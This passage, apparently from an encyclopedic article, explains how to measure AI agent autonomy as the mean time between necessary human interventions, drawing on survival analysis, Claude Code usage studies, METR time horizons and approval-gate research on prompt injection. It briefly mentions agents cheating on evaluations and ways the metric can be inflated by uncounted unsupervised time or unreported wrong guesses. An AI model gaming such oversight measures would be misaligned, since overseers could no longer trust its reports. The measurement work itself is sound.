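# Measuring AI agent autonomy as time between necessary human interventions

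## What the measure is and the statistics it uses

The time between necessary human interventions is a proposed measure of an AI agent's autonomy. It is the average time the agent works before a person has to step in, and a longer time counts as more autonomy. Engineers have long rated machines in the same way, by their mean time between failures, and most of the statistics used for this measure come from that work.

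### Agents, runs and interventions

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. There is no universally accepted definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which Lassiter and Bent quote in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) as evidence that even the leading companies stress different properties. The disagreement matters little for this measure, which depends on the system being able to work unaided for a stretch and on someone being able to tell when that stretch began and ended.

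A run is one piece of work by an agent, from the moment someone starts the agent until it stops for any reason. An intervention is any human act that corrects, redirects, unblocks or stops the agent during a run. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a company's billing records to a new database. Twenty minutes in, the agent needs a password, and the engineer supplies it. This is an intervention, and the run continues after it. Later the engineer approves a harmless command that the software would not execute without a click, which is also an intervention. If the engineer only reads the log, that doesn't count as an intervention.

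A necessary intervention is one without which the run would have failed or done harm, so the password counts but the click does not. A missed intervention is a point at which a human should have stepped in but nobody did. If the agent silently dropped a column of tax codes and the accountants found out at the end of the month, the run contained a missed intervention that does not appear in the log of human acts.

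### Why express autonomy as a waiting time

The idea is older than language models. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) report in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy in robotics broadly means the ability to operate without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long the robot stays useful while its operator attends to something else. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how things go wrong between people and agents, similarly compares systems by how much work they do between points of human involvement.

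A supervisor can plan a day around a waiting time, which is a practical advantage over other measures. Feng and his co-authors rank agents on five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest, but the levels don't give durations. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than k human interventions, where the evaluator chooses k. That share counts a five-minute task and a five-hour task equally, so it doesn't help a supervisor decide when to check on the agent. Interventions per step, which Lassiter and Bent list among safety measures, is much closer to a waiting time. It is the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps, so its inverse is the mean number of steps between interventions.

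*Minimal Oversight* (2026) defines a rather different measure, "autonomy time", as the expected time a chain of agents can operate without human intervention before the quality of its output falls below a set minimum. It models quality as drifting downwards with random jitter. If the drift is steady, the expected time until quality first crosses the minimum is the starting margin above the minimum divided by the speed of the drift. For example, if quality starts 0.2 above the minimum and loses 0.02 an hour, the expected time is ten hours. Autonomy time ends when quality falls below the minimum, whether or not anyone notices. Time between interventions ends only when a human acts, so an agent that nobody checks can score very high.

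One objection to this approach is that a count of all interventions would measure the permission settings at least as much as the agent. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action will run for only seconds between interventions, while a feeble one that never asks may run for hours. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. The measure counts only necessary interventions to try to remove the effect of the settings, but this may not fully work, because necessity depends on what would have happened had the human done nothing.

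The claim to test is that a longer time between necessary interventions means people can leave the agent alone for longer. This isn't true by definition, though it almost sounds that way, and explaining why takes a little survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times.

### Survival function and hazard

According to the NIST handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability*, these methods began with nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Engineers later adopted them to study component failures, and medical researchers use them to study how long patients survive after treatment. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue for applying the engineering version to AI, including agents.

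Let T be the time from the start of a run to its first necessary intervention. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, meaning that the run has not needed intervention by time t. It starts at 1 and never increases. If S(1 hour) = 0.9, nine in ten runs get through the first hour without needing intervention.

The hazard is the rate of intervention at a given moment among the runs that have not yet had one:

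h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

The hazard is the rate at which runs are leaving the intervention-free group, divided by the share of runs still in it. If 400 of 1,000 runs are still free of intervention after five hours, and 20 of those 400 need a person during the next half hour, the hazard around that point is 20/400 divided by 0.5 hours, or about 0.1 per hour. The calculation excludes the 600 runs that needed help earlier. NIST compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, since it is a rate at an instant and may be different a moment later.

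The hazard h(t) is also minus the derivative of the logarithm of S(t), so either function determines the other. Integrating the hazard from 0 to t and taking the exponential of minus the result gives S(t).

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. If it always equals 1/m, then

S(t) = exp(−t/m)

and the mean waiting time is m. This is the exponential distribution, and it is the only one with a constant hazard. It has no memory, a property that the research group Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) illustrates with radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute has nothing to do with its age. An agent with a constant hazard would be like that. A run that had gone eight hours without trouble would be no safer than one that had just begun, and no more "due" for trouble either.

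### A mean of ten hours

For an agent with a constant hazard and a mean waiting time of 10 hours, the formula gives how long a run can go at each level of confidence.

| Share of runs still free of intervention | Time reached |
|---|---|
| 37% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 6.9 hours |
| 80% | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 63 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes |

Only 37% of runs reach the mean without intervention, since exp(−1) is 0.37. If the mean is ten hours and a supervisor leaves for ten hours, 63% of runs will need someone during that time. The median is well below the mean because a minority of very long runs pulls the average up. NIST's *Exponential*, the handbook's page on this distribution, gives the median as about 0.693 of the mean. For 90% of runs to need no intervention while the supervisor is away, the supervisor has to return after about an hour, and for 99%, after six minutes.

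How long an agent can safely be left alone depends on what share of runs may go wrong, so the mean alone does not give a safe period of neglect. If the hazard is constant, a share p of runs will reach time m × ln(1/p) without needing an intervention, where m is the mean. Doubling the mean then doubles every time in the table, so for the same p, an agent with a longer mean can be left alone for longer.

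Without a constant hazard, even comparing agents by their mean times can mislead. A second agent might get stuck after 30 minutes in half of its runs and after 23.5 hours in the other half. Its mean is 12 hours, compared with 10 for the agent above, but it needs help within the first hour in half of its runs, while the agent above does in just under a tenth. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on how the American military tests its equipment, makes the general point that the mean time between failures determines the chance of completing a mission of a given length under an exponential distribution, but not under other distributions.

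### Runs that end too early

Most records of agents contain runs in which observation ended before any intervention, for example because the analyst set a two-hour limit or the log closed at midnight. Statisticians call these runs censored, because only a lower limit on the waiting time is known. If a run was cut off at two hours, the wait was longer than two hours, but we don't know how much longer.

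Discarding such runs is a serious mistake. If the ten-hour agent does 1,000 runs, each ending at the first necessary intervention or at two hours, whichever comes first, about 181 will have an intervention and 819 will reach the limit without one. The average waiting time in those 181 runs is 58 minutes. Counting the other 819 as if they had an intervention at two hours raises the average to only 1.8 hours, still far below ten.

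Dividing the total operating time of all 1,000 runs, including the censored ones, by the number of interventions gives the correct mean: about 1,813 hours divided by 181 is 10 hours. This works because the hazard in the example is constant. Runs that end because the agent has finished its task are harder to deal with, since no intervention was ever going to follow.

Censoring also leaves little evidence about good agents. NIST notes that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so 5 failures among 10 units are more informative than 2 among 1,000. Evaluators therefore have to observe a better agent for longer to estimate its failure rate with the same precision.

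### Mean time between interventions

The standard estimate of the mean time between interventions is exposure divided by the number of interventions, where exposure is the total amount of operation during which an intervention could have been recorded. This estimate is based on engineers' mean time between failures, which the National Research Council describes as total time on test divided by the number of failures observed, across all the items tested.

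The mean time between necessary interventions can differ from the mean time to the first one. If a run goes nine hours without trouble and then needs three interventions in its tenth and last hour, the time to the first is nine hours, but the mean time between interventions is ten hours divided by three, or 3 hours 20 minutes. The time to the first is useful for deciding when to check on a new run, while the mean time between interventions is useful for estimating how much human attention a fleet of agents will need in a month.

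Engineers use mean time to failure for things that fail once and mean time between failures for things that are repaired and returned to use. The two means agree if every repair leaves the item as good as new and failures occur at a constant rate. ASTM's *E3159 21* (2021), an industrial standard, gives electronic equipment as a plausible example, since replacing a component may restore the whole unit, but warns that other repaired items may be less robust than new ones. Because first and repeated failures can differ in this way, NIST reserves "hazard" for first failures and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for repeated ones. Correcting an agent could make later failures either less or more likely. The correction stays in the agent's working record and may prevent later mistakes, but an engineer may also fix only the visible error and leave the agent building on a half-broken database.

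### What every such figure needs

Whichever mean one chooses, the calculation needs an event, a clock and a record of exposure.

The event is a necessary intervention, and no formula defines what counts as one. Even for ordinary hardware, NIST leaves the definition of a failure to the reliability engineer and the customer. The clock is the unit used to measure the interval between events. Hours are the obvious choice, but Pan and colleagues also allow tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and miles. Miles are the unit for test cars, whose disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) California required companies to report. The research organisation METR uses a different clock for its time horizon, which rates agents by how long their tasks take a human.

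The input people most often leave out is the record of exposure. Agents that needed forty interventions last month may be dreadful or excellent, depending on whether they worked for fifty hours or fifty thousand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* of reliability terms defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can possibly occur. By this definition, a night that an agent spends idle, waiting for a reply, should not count. Hours in which nobody would have noticed a problem should not count either, because no intervention could have been recorded, and including them increases the measured time between interventions without any change in the agent. Somebody must therefore be in a position to step in during every hour counted, even though people want the measure so that they can stop watching.

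## Choosing the clock

Evaluators can measure an agent's working time in several ways, which can rank the same agents differently. Elapsed time is the wall-clock time from the start of a stretch of work to its end. Active time leaves out periods when the agent is only waiting. Evaluators can also count tool calls or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or estimate how long a human would need to do the same work.

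### The same work on different clocks

Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls a minute and needs help once per 200 calls, or every 20 minutes. Then the provider moves the model to faster hardware, the agent makes 25 calls a minute, and it needs help every 8 minutes. The time between interventions has fallen by 60%, even though the agent gets stuck at the same points and the supervisor gives the same answers. Providers do change speeds by this much. Anthropic released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, although the rate of tool calls would rise by less because the tools also take time to run.

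Counting tool calls removes the effect of speed, but it gives a lower score to an agent that does the same work in fewer calls. A third agent might do in 50 calls what the other two do in 200, and also need help once in that amount of work. The figures below assume that a human would take two hours to do the same work.

| Agent | Tool calls per intervention | Calls a minute | Minutes per intervention | Human hours of work per intervention |
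|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Fast | 200 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| Economical | 50 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Elapsed time suits a supervisor who wants to know when to check on the agent again, because supervisors plan their own day by the clock. Tool calls are better for an engineer comparing two versions of one agent on the same tasks, since the count doesn't change with the load on the provider's servers. Active time is a compromise that excludes waiting but still reflects the agent's speed, so it suits someone who wants to know how long an agent can keep working. The last column is the relevant one for deciding how much work to hand over. A job that would take a human 20 hours needs ten interventions with any of these agents, and the agents differ only in whether those interventions are spread over 200, 80 or 50 minutes.

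None of these clocks measures how long the human is busy, so typing a password and redesigning a database each count as one intervention. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured the human's active time instead. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This is a good way to measure how much of the user's time an agent saves, but it doesn't measure how long the agent can work without the user.

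### Elapsed time in Claude Code

Anthropic used elapsed time in its February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent. It measured turn duration, the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it finished the task, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Users interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, and the rest end when Claude finishes or asks a question. Only some of those questions were necessary interventions. Turn duration therefore measures how long people and Claude go between exchanges, which overlaps with the time between necessary interventions but isn't the same.

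The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before the study. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The median is probably short because most requests are small, not because Claude typically gets stuck after 45 seconds.

The change was in the longest turns. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January; the study also gives a figure of about 42 minutes. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, interprets the same chart as showing a rebound after the release of Opus 4.6.

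Anthropic offers two guesses about the dip. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The growth in users would be enough on its own. Suppose the number of turns doubles and none of the new users' turns are long. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the published 99.9th percentile drops to what used to be the 99.8th, even though neither the model nor the existing users' behavior has changed.

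Anthropic notes that turn duration rose smoothly across model releases, whereas an effect of capability alone should have produced jumps. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. This is reasonable, but the rise would also look smooth if users switched to new models gradually. Anthropic acknowledges that turn duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may shorten turns by finishing the same work sooner, while users who attempt harder tasks lengthen them, and the study measures only the net effect.

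### What experienced users do

The study also measured how people supervise. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Although more experienced users auto-approved more often, they also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

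Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, though it allows that experienced users may simply bring harder tasks. Interruptions per turn also can't be converted directly into time between interventions, because turns vary in length. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long on average as beginners' turns, then 9% per turn for experienced users and 5% for beginners are the same rate per minute. If their turns are three times as long, experienced users interrupt less often per minute than beginners do.

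The internal figures have the same weakness. From August to December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The mean time between interventions rose by a factor of 1.6 if the average session length stayed the same, by less if it fell, and by more if it grew. The count also includes unnecessary interventions. The drop is still the most persuasive number in the study because results improved as interventions fell, whereas worse results would have suggested that staff were neglecting to supervise Claude.

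Anthropic lists several limits of its study. The data come from one provider, and the session data come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Software is easy to test, so supervision habits may not carry over to law or medicine. Claude classified the sessions for complexity and success, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The data cover only late 2025 to early 2026.

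All the turn durations also come from interactive sessions, so they exclude jobs that people start and leave running. This omission probably matters more every month. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, also excludes non-interactive use, though it acknowledges that such use is a substantial share of activity. The same page links to a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That is about 350 times as long as a 45-minute turn, so the February figures don't show the limit of what agents do unattended.

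### Long runs that are mostly waiting

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on the Claude Code records of the software vendor's customers, reports a longer tail, with turns of 27 minutes at the 99th percentile and 94 minutes at the 99.9th. The 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's January figure, but the customers, months and definition all differ. Jellyfish counts from the first minute of a turn to the last and adds one, so its median of one minute is the lowest value the formula can produce.

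In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile spiked above 150 minutes when customers first adopted Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, then settled near 90 minutes by late April, back in the range seen with Opus 4.6. The spike looks more like the result of people trying out a new model than a lasting change in the model's capabilities.

Jellyfish separates wall minutes, which include idle gaps, from active minutes, in which the software showed some sign of activity. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had been running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Much long-running work on user interfaces and data pipelines was mostly waiting for test suites and other jobs, while work on login and permissions had the lowest share of idle time.

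Whether to count waiting time depends on what the figure is for. If an agent waits three hours for tests, its supervisor has three free hours, so the wait counts for them. An estimate of how often the agent goes wrong should exclude the wait, because counting idle time as exposure distorts the hazard rate. If the risk is constant per tool call, it is constant per minute only while the agent works at a steady pace. It falls almost to zero during the wait and returns when work resumes. A company could multiply its agents' elapsed time between interventions just by having a slow test suite.

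### Counting actions instead of minutes

Anthropic's June follow-up counts the actions Claude takes per user prompt, whereas the February study tracked minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The average is around 10 actions per prompt, and some prompts lead to more than 100. Claude takes about eight actions per prompt when users make most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude makes most of the planning decisions.

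The user's experience with the subject makes a large difference to how much Claude does between prompts. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Claude did 2.4 times as much per prompt for experts when measured by actions, but more than five times as much when measured by words, because experts' prompts led to more writing per action. An evaluator's choice between tool calls and tokens can therefore double the apparent difference between two groups, and neither count measures the quality of the work.

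Tool calls are sometimes the only clock available. Customers who build their own agents reach Anthropic's models through an interface that handles separate requests, which Anthropic cannot reliably join into sessions. For these customers, the February study analysed 998,481 tool calls, using Claude to judge from each call's context whether a human was involved. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

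In principle, an evaluator could estimate the mean number of calls between interventions by counting both in a random sample of isolated calls, without reconstructing sessions. But labeling a call as having a human in the loop doesn't show that intervention was necessary. The human may read each result and do nothing, so 73% involvement doesn't mean that 73% of calls needed intervention.

Calls also vary in how much work they represent. Reading a short file is one call, and so is launching a training job that costs thousands of dollars. An agent that bundles twenty commands into one script makes one call where another makes twenty. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a model that uses more words for the same work would seem to go further between interventions.

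### Human time and METR's time horizon

Human time avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the agent works. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it has only expert estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and staff review suspicious successes in case the agent got its score by cheating.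 Finally it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

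The horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, falls steeply as the required success rate rises. It was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's evaluation copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this is pure extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

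METR explains on its page that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in human time, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon might correspond to twenty minutes of running. Jellyfish confused the two when it took METR's trend to mean that agents would be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

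No human helps during METR's tests, so there are no interventions to time. Each run ends in success or failure, and the success rate is in effect the share of tasks an agent completes with zero interventions. In a failed run, the agent must have needed help at some point, but the score doesn't record when. Forethought's half-life essay fits a survival curve to these data, with human minutes on the time axis.

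Unattended time can also be much longer than the horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among many workers. A long task, as METR uses the term, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent with a modest horizon could therefore work through a queue of short tasks for days without help, if it were very reliable on them.

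Anthropic compared METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with its own 99.9th percentile turn length, about 42 minutes. It said the two figures together suggest that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, but warned that the metrics are not directly comparable. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and an agent that works seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. The difference in clocks could therefore explain the whole gap. Models may well be able to handle more autonomy than they are given, and the internal data on falling interventions point that way, but this comparison can't establish it.

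### METR's newest estimates

The 2025 paper put the time horizons of the best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, the human times for those were more often guesses, and the best models were close to solving the whole set. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

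METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of results, published on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the original ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well past the 16-hour mark, and the longer tasks let METR measure in that range. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the clock has become less certain for the newest models.

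*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour estimate anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons also depend on how they are fitted. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

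Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Likewise, if one agent does ten times as much human work between interventions as another, the difference in difficulty depends on the amounts being compared.

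The kind of work also matters. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with results that a program can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. OpenAI's data record both how long a task would take a person and whether anyone helped the agent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

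Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents do in practice. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's results are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam obtained the higher figures by converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some may also arise because real workloads include tasks that nobody could complete. Even if half the gap is an artefact, evaluators shouldn't assume that a horizon measured on benchmark tasks applies in an office without testing it there.

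### Is an hour of ten subagents one hour or ten?

A modern agent often splits a job among subagents, copies that work in parallel on separate parts. If ten subagents work for an hour, one hour passes for the supervisor, but the agents run for ten hours in total. Each figure is a correct measure of exposure, but for a different question.

Suppose ten subagents run at the same time, and each needs help on average once in ten hours of its own running, with a constant hazard and independent failures. The hazards add up, so the group needs help about once an hour. The chance that an hour passes without any call for help is 37%, compared with 90% for a single agent. In general, with n subagents and a mean of m hours each, the average wait until the first intervention is m/n. A supervisor can therefore be busy all day even if each subagent runs ten hours between interventions.

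Failures are unlikely to be independent, since subagents usually run on the same model and take instructions from the same lead agent. In the extreme case, one bad instruction stops all ten at once, the average wait goes back up to ten hours, and the supervisor sends one correction to all ten. This counts as one intervention in ten hours for the group, or ten interventions in 100 agent-hours for the individual subagents, and the mean is ten hours either way. But a company that divides 100 agent-hours by one correction can report a mean of 100 hours. Exposure and interventions have to be counted in the same unit, either the group or the individual subagent.

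Parallel work makes an agent look less autonomous if only elapsed time is measured. Anthropic notes that subagents tend to shorten turns. If ten subagents finish in six minutes a job that would take one agent an hour, turn duration falls by 90%, even though the job is the same and the user was needed no more often. Agent-hours correct for this, provided the evaluator excludes time the lead agent spends only waiting for the others. If the lead agent waited for all six minutes, including that time would raise the total from 60 to 66 agent-minutes.

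Human time can measure either the quantity of work or its difficulty, and the two differ when work is split among subagents. If ten subagents each complete a task that would take a human one hour, they have done ten human hours of work in total, which is a fair denominator for interventions per unit of work. But they have not completed a ten-hour task in METR's sense, which is a single task that would take a human ten hours, and their success is no evidence that any of them could.

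People also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. METR (2026) found that this complicates its studies of software developers, because the time a developer takes over one task means little when several are in progress. Concurrent sessions also complicate exposure, since someone with five agents open may be reading only one agent's output and miss trouble in the other four.

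## Deciding which interventions were necessary

The evaluator divides exposure by the number of necessary interventions. A log doesn't show which interventions were necessary, so the evaluator has to judge whether the run would have failed or done harm if the human had not intervened.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code. The last column of the table shows how the definition of a necessary intervention applies to each common reason.

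| Reason | Share | Was it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude stopped to:** | **of Claude's stops** | |
| offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Only if Claude's own choice would have failed |
| get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Yes, if Claude couldn't get them itself |
| clarify a vague request | 13% | Only if Claude's best guess would have failed |
| request credentials or access | 12% | Yes |
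| get approval | 11% | Only if the action would have failed or done harm |
| **The user interrupted because:** | **of interruptions** | |
| Claude lacked technical context or needed correcting | 32% | Only if Claude would not have recovered alone |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Yes if it was stuck or doing harm, no if the user was impatient |
| the user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | No, the run simply ended |
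| the user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No, the run simply ended |
| the user changed the requirements | 5% | No, a new run began |

These reasons cover 92% of Claude's stops but only 68% of the interruptions, so almost a third of the interruptions had some other cause.

It is hard to tell whether a user stopped an agent because of a real fault or out of impatience. An agent that has frozen will never finish, so stopping it is necessary. If a user gives up after two minutes on an agent that would have finished in three, the intervention was unnecessary, but the log may look the same.

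Takeovers cause a similar problem, because a user may take over after having given up on the agent or just to commit the finished code by hand. Only the first indicates that the agent failed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) uses a "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent acts again. This separates takeovers from corrections, but the evaluator still has to find out why the user took over.

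A change of requirements isn't evidence of a failure by the agent, which was following the instructions it had. Requests for credentials are necessary, but they often reflect poor preparation by the user. The same agent will run longer between interventions if the user supplies every password at the start.

### Whether to count the agent's questions

If an agent asks a question and waits, the run stalls until someone answers. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts every answer as a necessary intervention, along with every approval of a harmless action. To exclude these approvals, the evaluator has to compare the actual run with one in which the agent didn't have to wait, either because no approval was required or because it acted on its best guess. Supplying a missing password still counts as necessary under this comparison because guessing would not have helped.

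By this rule, requests for credentials and unavailable diagnostic information count as necessary. They make up 33% of Claude's stops, assuming Claude could never have found the information itself. Another 48% are choices and clarifications, and whether those were necessary depends on what Claude would have guessed. If approvals never count, between 33% and 81% of stops were necessary, leaving aside the unlisted reasons. For an agent that stops to ask ten times in ten hours, the mean time between necessary interventions could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 3 hours.

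One argument for counting every question as a necessary intervention is that somebody has to be there to answer it. An agent that asks about a harmless preference every ten minutes can't work through the night alone, even if it would have guessed the answers correctly. Counting every question also means the evaluator doesn't have to work out what the agent would have guessed.

The argument against counting an agent's own stops as interventions is that this penalises the agent for stopping when it should. An agent that guessed wrongly and carried on would score better until someone noticed the mistake. Developers would also have a reason to discourage questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and regards such stops as a form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it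 does on the simplest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

It is better to count a question as necessary only if the agent's best guess would have led to failure, and to also publish the total number of questions. The agent can record its guess before asking, so that the evaluator can compare it with the user's answer. A mismatch does not prove that the question was necessary, because the user may have preferred one of two workable designs.

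### Counting every human act

Evaluators can decide whether an intervention was necessary in four ways: treat every human act as necessary, check whether quality fell below a threshold, ask experts, or replay the run without the human.

Treating every human intervention as necessary takes the least work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines public records of a coding agent's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. It counts any feedback that a developer directs at the agent on a pull request as an intervention. This method requires no judgement and works on very large samples, but it gives a request to rename a variable the same weight as a warning that the agent is about to delete customer data. It also misses every failure that nobody noticed.

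Approvals can be counted in the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A security policy tracks which data the agent can trust, and asks a human to approve any action that it can't clear. For each task i, let v(i) be the number of actions that need approval. The paper defines two measures:

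HITL load = the sum of v(i) over the tasks completed successfully

TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed successfully with v(i) ≤ k

In tests with OpenAI's older o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action had a human-in-the-loop (HITL) load of 48.2. When the agent needed approval only for actions that the security policy couldn't clear, the load fell to 32.4 and the task completion rate (TCR) stayed the same. About a third of the approvals had therefore added no security beyond what the policy provided by itself.

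The count also depends on how the software groups its requests for approval. If an agent has to act on ten items in an untrusted email, the user can approve the ten actions one by one or vouch for the email once. Vouching for the email reduces the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load from ten interventions to one, although the agent does the same work.

HITL load excludes failed tasks because agents often repeated blocked actions in them, and a real user would have given up. An agent that fails every task therefore has a perfect load of zero. TCR@k avoids this by keeping failed tasks in the denominator. With o3-mini as the model, the paper's own planner, Prudentia, completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always had to ask.

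Both measures show how often a gate stops the agent, but not how often an intervention was necessary. The tests are run without attackers and on the assumption that a human would approve every request, so by the definition used here none of those approvals was necessary. The frequency of stops is still useful because people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them.

### Quality below a threshold

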